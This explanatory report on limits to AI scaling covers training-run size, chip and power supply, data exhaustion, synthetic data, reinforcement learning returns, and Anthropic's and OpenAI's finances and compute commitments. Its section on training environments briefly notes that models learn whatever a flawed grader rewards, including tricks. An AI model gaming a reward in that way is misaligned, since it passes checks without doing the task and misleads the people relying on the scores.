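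Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that data movement would make training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient, assuming three months of training and 2024 technology. The underlying paper, *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), puts the limit at about 10^28 FLOP. Faster chips don't necessarily raise the limit. The H100 has a lower limit than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network connections.

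Above this limit, extra chips still help, but less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a typical case in which the share of a chip's speed that a developer can use falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips. With eight times as many chips, each works at half its former efficiency, so training goes four times as fast and each FLOP costs twice as much. A developer with enough money could still keep adding chips.

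The second limit is much harder to overcome. It comes from *latency*, the minimum delay in sending even a tiny message between chips. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and trains on 20*N* tokens (words or pieces of words), as Chinchilla scaling recommends. With *B* tokens in each batch, it needs 20*N*/*B* steps. In each step the chips must exchange results about four times for every layer of the model, and each exchange takes at least the latency *t*. If the model has *L* layers and the run can last a time *T*,

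*(20N / B) × 4 × L × t ≤ T, so N ≤ T × B / (80 × L × t).*

Epoch AI assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and a three-month training run. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has nearly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. Adding chips beyond this point doesn't help, because communication delays between them would take up the whole three months.

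In the formula, training compute grows with the square of *N*, so doubling the batch size, or halving the latency or the number of layers, would quadruple the largest possible run. Latency has improved more slowly than other aspects of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think it could fall at most tenfold with anything like current technology, which would allow runs 100 times as large.

Larger batches look more promising, but above a certain size, adding more text to a batch barely improves the adjustment to the model. One study found that this size grows faster with the amount of training text than Epoch AI had assumed. If that is right, training stays efficient up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Models with fewer but wider layers would also help, but little research has been published on how well they work.

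Specialised high-speed links already on sale in 2024 could also raise the first limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that these links could support efficient runs of about 10^30 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will pass 2 × 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. Developers will probably have to redesign parts of their training by then, but they have several ways to do it.

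Communication also matters when a developer spreads a run across several sites to get more electricity, but long distances still allow very large runs. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, data centres across the United States exchange updates through an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A full exchange takes at least 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

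The amount of data that sites must exchange is a bigger problem. With a single standard network switch at each site, a training run could reach only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected more and better switches to raise this limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Reinforcement learning may need less communication, because sites can generate many of the model's practice attempts separately.

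### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the more optimistic assumptions in Epoch AI's 2024 study, which projected that the number of chips produced would grow by 30–100% a year. Sales of computing power have since grown 2.5-fold a year, which means about 77% more chips annually if chips become 1.41 times as fast every year.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must total about 100 million. If the total is 53 million at the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 100 million around September 2027. That is more than two years before the forecast's deadline, which leaves some room for the delay a serious memory shortage could cause.

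The power capacity of AI data centres has also grown faster than expected. The 2024 study started from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023, and its central estimate implied about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. By then OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts. If other companies' chips use about as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's, and 72% of the operating chips are in the United States, American AI data centres had roughly 10 to 13 gigawatts. Grid delays may have held up individual projects, but total capacity still exceeded the forecast.

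Single sites are further from Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 35% efficiency, it could perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nine times the training compute of Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion, at its expected size in January 2028, could reach 1.1 × 10^28 in the same time. Even with 8-bit numbers and an eight-month run, Hyperion would reach only about 5 × 10^28, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. A run of that size before 2030 would therefore require a much bigger site or have to be split across several large ones.

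### Export controls and a disruption in Taiwan

American export controls affect who gets AI chips more than how many TSMC makes. If Nvidia is barred from selling chips to China, it can sell them elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply. The controls can therefore slow Chinese developers considerably while hardly changing the total number of AI chips worldwide.

A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan would be far more serious, because it could cut off new chips for everyone. Higher prices would add little supply, since no other company could quickly replace TSMC's factories. TSMC's plants abroad will reduce this risk slowly. Its second Arizona fab should open in 2027 and its second Japanese fab in 2028, both making 3-nanometre chips. But Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six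 overseas.

If the supply of new chips stopped, AI would not stop at once, because existing chips would keep working. A single frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of the leading AI chips, so the largest runs could in principle grow fivefold a year for two more years, until one run used over 60% of them. But competing companies own those chips and need many of them to serve customers and run experiments, so growth would probably slow much sooner.

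## Could useful training data run out?

A developer with plenty of chips and electricity still needs something to train on. Bigger models need more text because a model can fall short in two ways: it can be too small to represent the patterns in its training text, or it can see too few examples of them. The formula behind Chinchilla scaling adds the two shortfalls together for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

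*error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*E* is the floor, and the other constants come from experiments. A developer who enlarges only the model shrinks the first shortfall and leaves the second as it was. Because α and β are about equal, Chinchilla scaling keeps size and text in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so with *N* = *D*/20 and a compute budget *C*,

*C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives D = √(20C/6).*

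The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP requires 58 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, requires about 820 trillion.

### The 2024 forecast

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared this demand with the amount of text that people have put online. The figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision.

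Epoch AI estimated the supply from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, assuming an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use it several times, which Epoch AI counted as a three- to fivefold increase. Its summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That stock grows by at most 10% a year.

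The estimate of demand combines a projection based on compute with the past growth of training datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models. The median estimate is that demand will catch up with supply in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text to make inference cheaper, this would happen sooner, in 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter and in 2025 with 100 times.

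In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that repeating text did little harm, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. The 2028 forecast could change for similar reasons.

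### What developers used in 2026

No published dataset comes close to 300 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model focused on Korean, gives 12.5 trillion.

The largest published figure has grown about 1.5-fold a year, from 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek, well below the 2.4-fold trend. A developer starting from 33 trillion would reach 300 trillion in late 2028 if its data grew 2.4-fold a year, or around the end of 2031 at 1.5-fold. Both dates fall within the forecast window, but the leading closed developers don't publish their figures and may be further along.

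Some prominent people think the limit has already arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, which disagrees, quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI had "exhausted" all human data for training, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world had reached "peak data". Taken literally, these claims don't fit the estimates above, but they are more plausible if they refer only to good text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's developers repeated their best web text several times and used none of the large pools of medium-quality text they had.

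Developers also use some of this text by choice. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion parameters for each of its 33 trillion training tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10^25, FLOP. The formula above gives only 6 trillion tokens for that much compute. The comparison is rough, because Chinchilla scaling comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, and this one has 1.6 trillion in total. Training on extra text lets a developer use a smaller model, which costs less to run. A developer short of text could give up some of that saving and train a larger model on less text.

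### How often can a model read the same text?

The simplest response to a shortage is to repeat. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times and ended with an error only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. They fitted a formula in which *U* unique tokens, repeated *R* times after the first pass, are worth

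*D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))*

fresh tokens.

| Passes through the text | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 16 | 10.5× |
| 40 | 14.9× |
| Unlimited | 16× |

Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes 2.5 times as much compute but increases the equivalent amount of unrepeated text by less than half. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes three to five passes, so only gains from further passes would extend it.

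Even this formula overstates the value of repeated data, because it assumes that repetition never does harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. Each extra pass over the data did more damage than the last, and the damage started sooner in bigger models. The paper therefore recommends spending extra compute on a bigger model and fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured more passes. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes clearly beat a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten.

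Memorisation depends partly on training settings. *Weight decay* pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard value reduced the damage by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that also hiding some of the words at random helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

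### Spending more compute on the same text

A developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute could at most halve the reducible error, assuming it starts from the balanced point and α equals β. The shortfalls from limited model size and limited text are then equal, and an infinitely large model would remove only the first. A developer with unlimited text could get the same halving by growing model and text together. The reducible error then falls as C^(−α/2), so with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, halving it takes 2^(2/0.34), or about 59, times as much compute. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives roughly 100 times. Bigger models could thus deliver the equivalent of one more 100-fold scale-up after text runs out, though they would need much more actual compute than that.

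Better training methods might push this limit back. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By their estimate, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, however much compute it used. Distilling eight of these models into one kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. Their fitted trends suggest that the saving persists with more text, but DeepSeek's dataset is 165,000 times as large as theirs.

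### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. By that measure, the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. If all of it taught a language model as much as ordinary web text does, it would quadruple the raw stock of data. With training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by about 20 months. They conclude that images and video are too scarce to prevent a bottleneck.

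Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a small text collection could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language. But new code arrives slowly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's open models, lists 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub, equal to about half a percent of DeepSeek's dataset.

Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps a quadrillion tokens each. Using all of this text would postpone the bottleneck by only a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could use it all, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, and because rival companies own different parts of it. Licensed text is easier to obtain. DeepSeek lists it and public web data as its two main sources, but doesn't name the licensors.

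Paying people to write more would be slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers would get much more for their money by buying small amounts of expert material. Epoch AI found that leading developers had spent far less on data than on compute, but expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck.

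### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But training on such text could lead to *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that when each model trains on the previous model's output, the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain rare fact, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the fact. It remains available if the developer also includes the original human documents in every training set.

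The main reply to the model collapse result is that mixing human and generated text reduces the problem. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including Shumailov's own and one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Mixing still requires text written by people, which is getting harder to identify. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages, according to The Decoder.

To make synthetic data, developers now mostly use models to rewrite human documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, counting the compute spent on rewriting as part of the budget. Its human text came only from pages archived before 2023, to keep out AI-written pages. The best share of rewrites on general web text rose from under 10% in the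 smallest runs to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. At that size, a model trained on the mixture had 7% lower error than one trained on human text alone. It also beat the model that did the rewriting on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of the training compute.

Their other experiment is closer to the situation of a leading developer, who has no stronger model to learn from. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text, then showed it 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model so that it could follow instructions. It then rewrote the original text to help train a new model of equal size. With human text alone, a 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after three passes over the data. Adding rewrites gave a better result than any number of passes over the human text alone, and the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew.

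So rewriting gets more out of a fixed amount of text than repetition does, at least at this scale. But the experiment covers only one generation of rewriting, and model collapse results from many. The benefit also depends on the starting text, as the rewrites helped less on another collection of web text.

### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning needs no new human text for the model's practice attempts. In mathematics, a program can check each answer against the correct one, and in coding it can run tests. The scarce inputs are the problems and the *graders*, the programs or people that score the attempts. The problems, the graders and any software the model has to operate make up a *training environment*.

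Good environments are hard to make. A model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always completes, so developers need harder tasks as models improve. A badly designed grader is worse than none, because the model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks. Models may not yet be much help in building environments, since METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. If people have to build most environments, the supply depends on skilled labour as well as chips.

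### Does reinforcement learning pay?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025, Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning yields little per unit of compute. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord then extended the comparison to pre-training, using other estimates of how it compares with inference.

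| Gain | Pre-training | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3, at equal answer length | – | 3× | 10× |
| From 20% to 80% on the maths test | – | 100× | 10,000× |
| A jump like GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The 10,000 is a round number. A rise of 33 points per 100-fold increase would give about 4,000. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which gives about 7,000.

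Low yields are plausible because the feedback is sparse. A model learns something from every token it predicts in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Attempts also tend to get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

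According to Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning has added little to training costs so far because it started from almost nothing. A tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total training cost by less than 10%. But xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that the model already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and a million-fold increase is out of reach. Ord expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 and then mostly gains from longer answers, which add to the cost of each use.

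Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, consisting of a few slopes read off charts of early models, from a time when OpenAI had little reason to economise on a small part of its budget. It cites an experiment in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope halves the exponent, so Ord's 10,000 becomes 100 and his million becomes 1,000, which takes a little over four years at fivefold growth a year. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a researcher's blog post about a paper of that name, says that the published methods differ in so many small ways that their results often conflict.

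Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, so extra inference can't replace it on those tasks. Once a model can do something, the cost of doing it falls quickly. The cost of scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell by about two-thirds between April and December 2025.

The matter remains unsettled a year after Ord's essay. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at least as fast as before, which fits both Epoch AI's reply and the one or two jumps that Ord allowed for. Developers still don't publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

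### Which fields stay short of data?

Lovelace and colleagues note that mathematics and programming have relatively little human text, but these fields are the easiest to grade. They also gain the most from having a model rewrite the training text. Roberts and colleagues found that, at 10^22 FLOP, training only on rewrites cut error by 40% on mathematics and by almost half on code. This was partly because the rewriting model had seen better material in both fields.

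Training data is scarcer for small languages. After filtering, a large web collection holds only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Even with unlimited repetition, that would be worth at most 1.6 billion tokens of new text. Translation can fill part of the gap. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into twelve languages, mostly spoken in India. Making Indic text 10% of the training mixture brought large gains, and raising the share further added less. Text translated from English will still lack much of what a language's speakers know and write about.

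The shortage of training data will probably last longest for work that nobody can grade quickly, such as choosing a research question or running an organisation. Text about these subjects exists, but a program can't check the result, and the real outcome may take years to appear. Legal work can be checked only in part. Adding generated legal text to the training data of one of Nvidia's smaller models raised its average on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7, but those tests have known answers, whereas a client's problem often has none.

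A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to shift progress towards coding and mathematics than to stop it this decade. The shift may not last, since Epoch AI says much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning to other fields. The shift would also be easy to miss, because the Epoch Capabilities Index consists of scorable tests.

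## Can AI revenue repay the investment?

Coding brings in much of AI revenue and is also one of the easiest kinds of work to make training tasks for. Anthropic, which owes a large part of its growth to its coding agent, Claude Code, overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. Whether such revenue can repay the investment depends on how much companies spend, how long the equipment lasts and how much of what customers pay reaches the equipment's owners.

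### What a year of spending has to earn

Suppose companies spend $700 billion on capex in one year, roughly what the four largest hyperscalers plan for 2026. The rest of the example rests on round assumptions:

- 60% of the money buys chips that last five years, and 40% buys buildings and power equipment that last fifteen.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year on the whole $700 billion.
- Running costs, such as electricity and staff, take 20% of revenue.

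*Depreciation* spreads the cost of an asset over its life. The chips cost $420 billion, or $84 billion a year, and the rest costs $280 billion, or about $19 billion a year, which makes $103 billion in total. The return adds $70 billion. Since only 80% of revenue is left after running costs, the owners need

*($103 billion + $70 billion) / 0.8 = $216 billion a year.*

If the chips last only three years, depreciation rises to $159 billion and the required revenue to $286 billion.

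This requirement is slightly too high because it includes a return on the full investment every year, even though investors get part of their money back each year. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, the required revenue is about $185 billion, or $257 billion if the chips last three years.

More importantly, $216 billion covers only one year's spending. If the four hyperscalers spend $425 billion in 2025, $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, repaying all three years' spending will take about $660 billion of revenue a year. Some of that spending goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but other companies are also building AI data centres.

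### How long do chips last?

Companies choose the equipment lifetime they assume in their accounts, within limits that auditors accept, and a longer one makes current profits look better. In the example, assuming five years instead of three raises reported profit by $56 billion a year without changing how much cash anyone has spent. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that the big companies were understating depreciation by assuming lifetimes that were too long, because new AI chips appear every two or three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years and that chips from 2020 were still busy. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

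Both sides can be right about the chips, because a chip that still works may no longer earn much. The owner of a $30,000 H100 needs about $9,000 a year, before running costs, to recover the price over five years and earn a 10% return. But each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. If competition pushes rents down at the same rate, the chip's rent will fall by about a third each year.

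| Year | Rent | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $4,100 | $19,100 |
| 4 | $2,700 | $21,800 |
| 5 | $1,800 | $23,600 |

The rent covers the $1,300 a year for electricity until the sixth year, so the owner has good reason to keep the chip running. But five years of rent add up to less than the price of the chip, so an owner who expects rents to fall like this has to charge much more at the start.

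Rents fall more slowly or even rise when computing power is scarce, as it was in late 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026, in Spanish) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short notice when demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract. The article quotes the company's prospectus as stating that computing bought this way "currently costs much more" than under long-term contracts. Old chips keep earning well in these conditions. They would earn much less if the supply of new chips caught up with demand, or if electricity were so scarce that owners had to unplug old chips to make room for more efficient ones.

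A long contract moves the risk of chips losing their value early from the owner to the customer. Anthropic leases Google's AI chips (TPUs) from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years. If the chips lose most of their value after three years, Anthropic still has to pay for the other two.

### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It released a first prospectus in October, then an amendment with third-quarter results, then a final version. OpenAI remains private, so its figures come from documents that journalists have seen.

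| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, excluding pay in shares |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (October) | Nearly $50 billion (September) |

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft. Revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

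The $81 billion is a run rate, which reflects Anthropic's pace of revenue at the end of October, not its revenue for any year. Sources told Reuters earlier that the company expected its run rate to reach about $100 billion by the end of December. If it grows steadily to that level, revenue for all of 2026 will be only about $56 billion, because the run rate was lower for most of the year.

Its net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would owe, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating result is more informative, and it went from a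 profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when Anthropic bought the expensive extra computing.

Serving customers is very profitable by itself. In the first half of 2026, it cost Anthropic $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after these costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after it also paid for marketing and sales partners' fees. At least two-thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use.

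If Anthropic stopped developing new models, any large profits would be short-lived. The price of a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year, so its existing models would soon be worth little. Research is therefore a running cost, like electricity, as long as rivals keep improving their models.

### How much does OpenAI earn?

In late September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently told investors it was approaching $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. The higher figure came from an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does, so the difference doesn't represent lost sales.

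*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains the difference. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

OpenAI's later results confirm that the $70 billion run rate cannot be revenue on its own books. That rate equals $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that much in September, only $4.2 billion of its $10.0 billion third-quarter revenue would be left for July and August combined, less than it earned in an average two months of the second quarter. A September run rate of $50 billion is possible, but only if revenue grew by about 28% a month during the quarter.

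The choice of method greatly affects how the two companies compare. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of every dollar it earns through them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), and sales through these partners made up half its revenue in 2025. If they still do, counting only what Anthropic keeps would lower its September run rate from $71 billion to about $65 billion.

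| Run rate, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all partner sales | $71 billion | Nearly $70 billion |
| Counting only the company's share | About $65 billion | Nearly $50 billion |

The two were thus about level by the first method, while Anthropic was roughly 30% ahead by the second.

OpenAI's losses are much larger by any method. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. But costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report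 based on the Wall Street Journal's. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion.

Part of the explanation is that most people use ChatGPT for free. About 100 million customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI has started showing advertisements, which it expects will raise margins. Its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now bring in more than half of its revenue.

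### From customers to data-centre owners

The owners of the data centres need $216 billion a year, but they receive only the part of the labs' revenue that is spent on compute. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute ($5.6 billion of $11.6 billion). If every lab spent the same share, customers would have to pay the labs about $450 billion a year for the owners to receive $216 billion.

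The owners of AI chips have income besides what the AI labs pay them, because much of the world's AI computing power helps Meta and Google choose posts and advertisements or serves other cloud customers. That income may be large, but the companies rarely report how much of it comes from AI chips. An estimate that counts only sales of AI models leaves it out and so overstates the gap between investment and revenue.

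OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year. Data-centre owners therefore receive more from OpenAI than its customers pay it, and OpenAI's investors cover the difference.

### Why reports give such different totals for Anthropic's commitments

Between September and November 2026, the reported total Anthropic had agreed to spend on computing rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the increase came from new contracts, but the totals also include different things.

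| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, September | Six partners, including AMD |
| $637 billion | First public prospectus, 26 October | Seven large contracts, without AMD |
| $782–807 billion | The same prospectus | Those seven, AMD and an estimate for Google chips to be delivered in 2028–2031 |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
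| $900.9 billion | Final prospectus, November | The same, updated |

The first total is in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* and equals the sum of its parts: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. By October the SpaceXAI and Microsoft deals had grown, and the public prospectus also listed two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, but left its total blank.

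Outsiders had to add up the contracts themselves. The $637 billion is almost certainly the sum of the seven contracts with stated amounts in Tom's Hardware's list. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $630 billion for seven contracts, probably the same ones. Adding AMD and the later Google chips raises the total to $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the $807 billion, which MarketWatch also reported, mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

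Anthropic's own total is higher because it includes contracts that the first prospectus did not list separately. By November the same seven came to about $644 billion, leaving roughly $257 billion of the $900.9 billion for everything else. Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* mentions leases on data centres, memory and chips. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* puts one lease, for data-centre space in Kentucky, at $19 billion.

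Anthropic's total excludes the Google chips the company expects from 2028. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts all the agreements without a fixed dollar commitment at another $150–175 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Some of the $900.9 billion is not firmly committed. In the 2 November version, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that one side could end. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost specialist quoted by Mint, thinks the ten-year Amazon contract will almost certainly be renegotiated long before it ends.

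### Can Anthropic pay?

The timing of the payments matters as much as the total. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $451 billion, roughly half the total, by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised about $105 billion more by selling shares. It has used little of what investors gave it. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

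After that, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, more than Anthropic's October run rate. In the second quarter, other costs took 43% of revenue, leaving 57% for compute and operating profit. If Anthropic spent all of that 57% on compute, it would need about $206 billion in annual revenue to make these payments without using its savings, or 2.5 times its October run rate.

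Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $65 billion in July. It grew about 4.5% a month in August and September, then 14% in October. At the average rate of roughly 7.6% a month, it would reach $206 billion in about 13 months, around when the larger payments begin.

Anthropic could also survive for some time with no growth. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, 57% of it would add up to about $195 billion by the end of 2030. With the $237 billion from savings and the share sale, Anthropic would have $432 billion, close to the $451 billion it owes by then. But paying that would use up all its cash, and it would still owe about $450 billion for later years. It couldn't buy anything beyond what it has already ordered, so it would probably fall behind its competitors.

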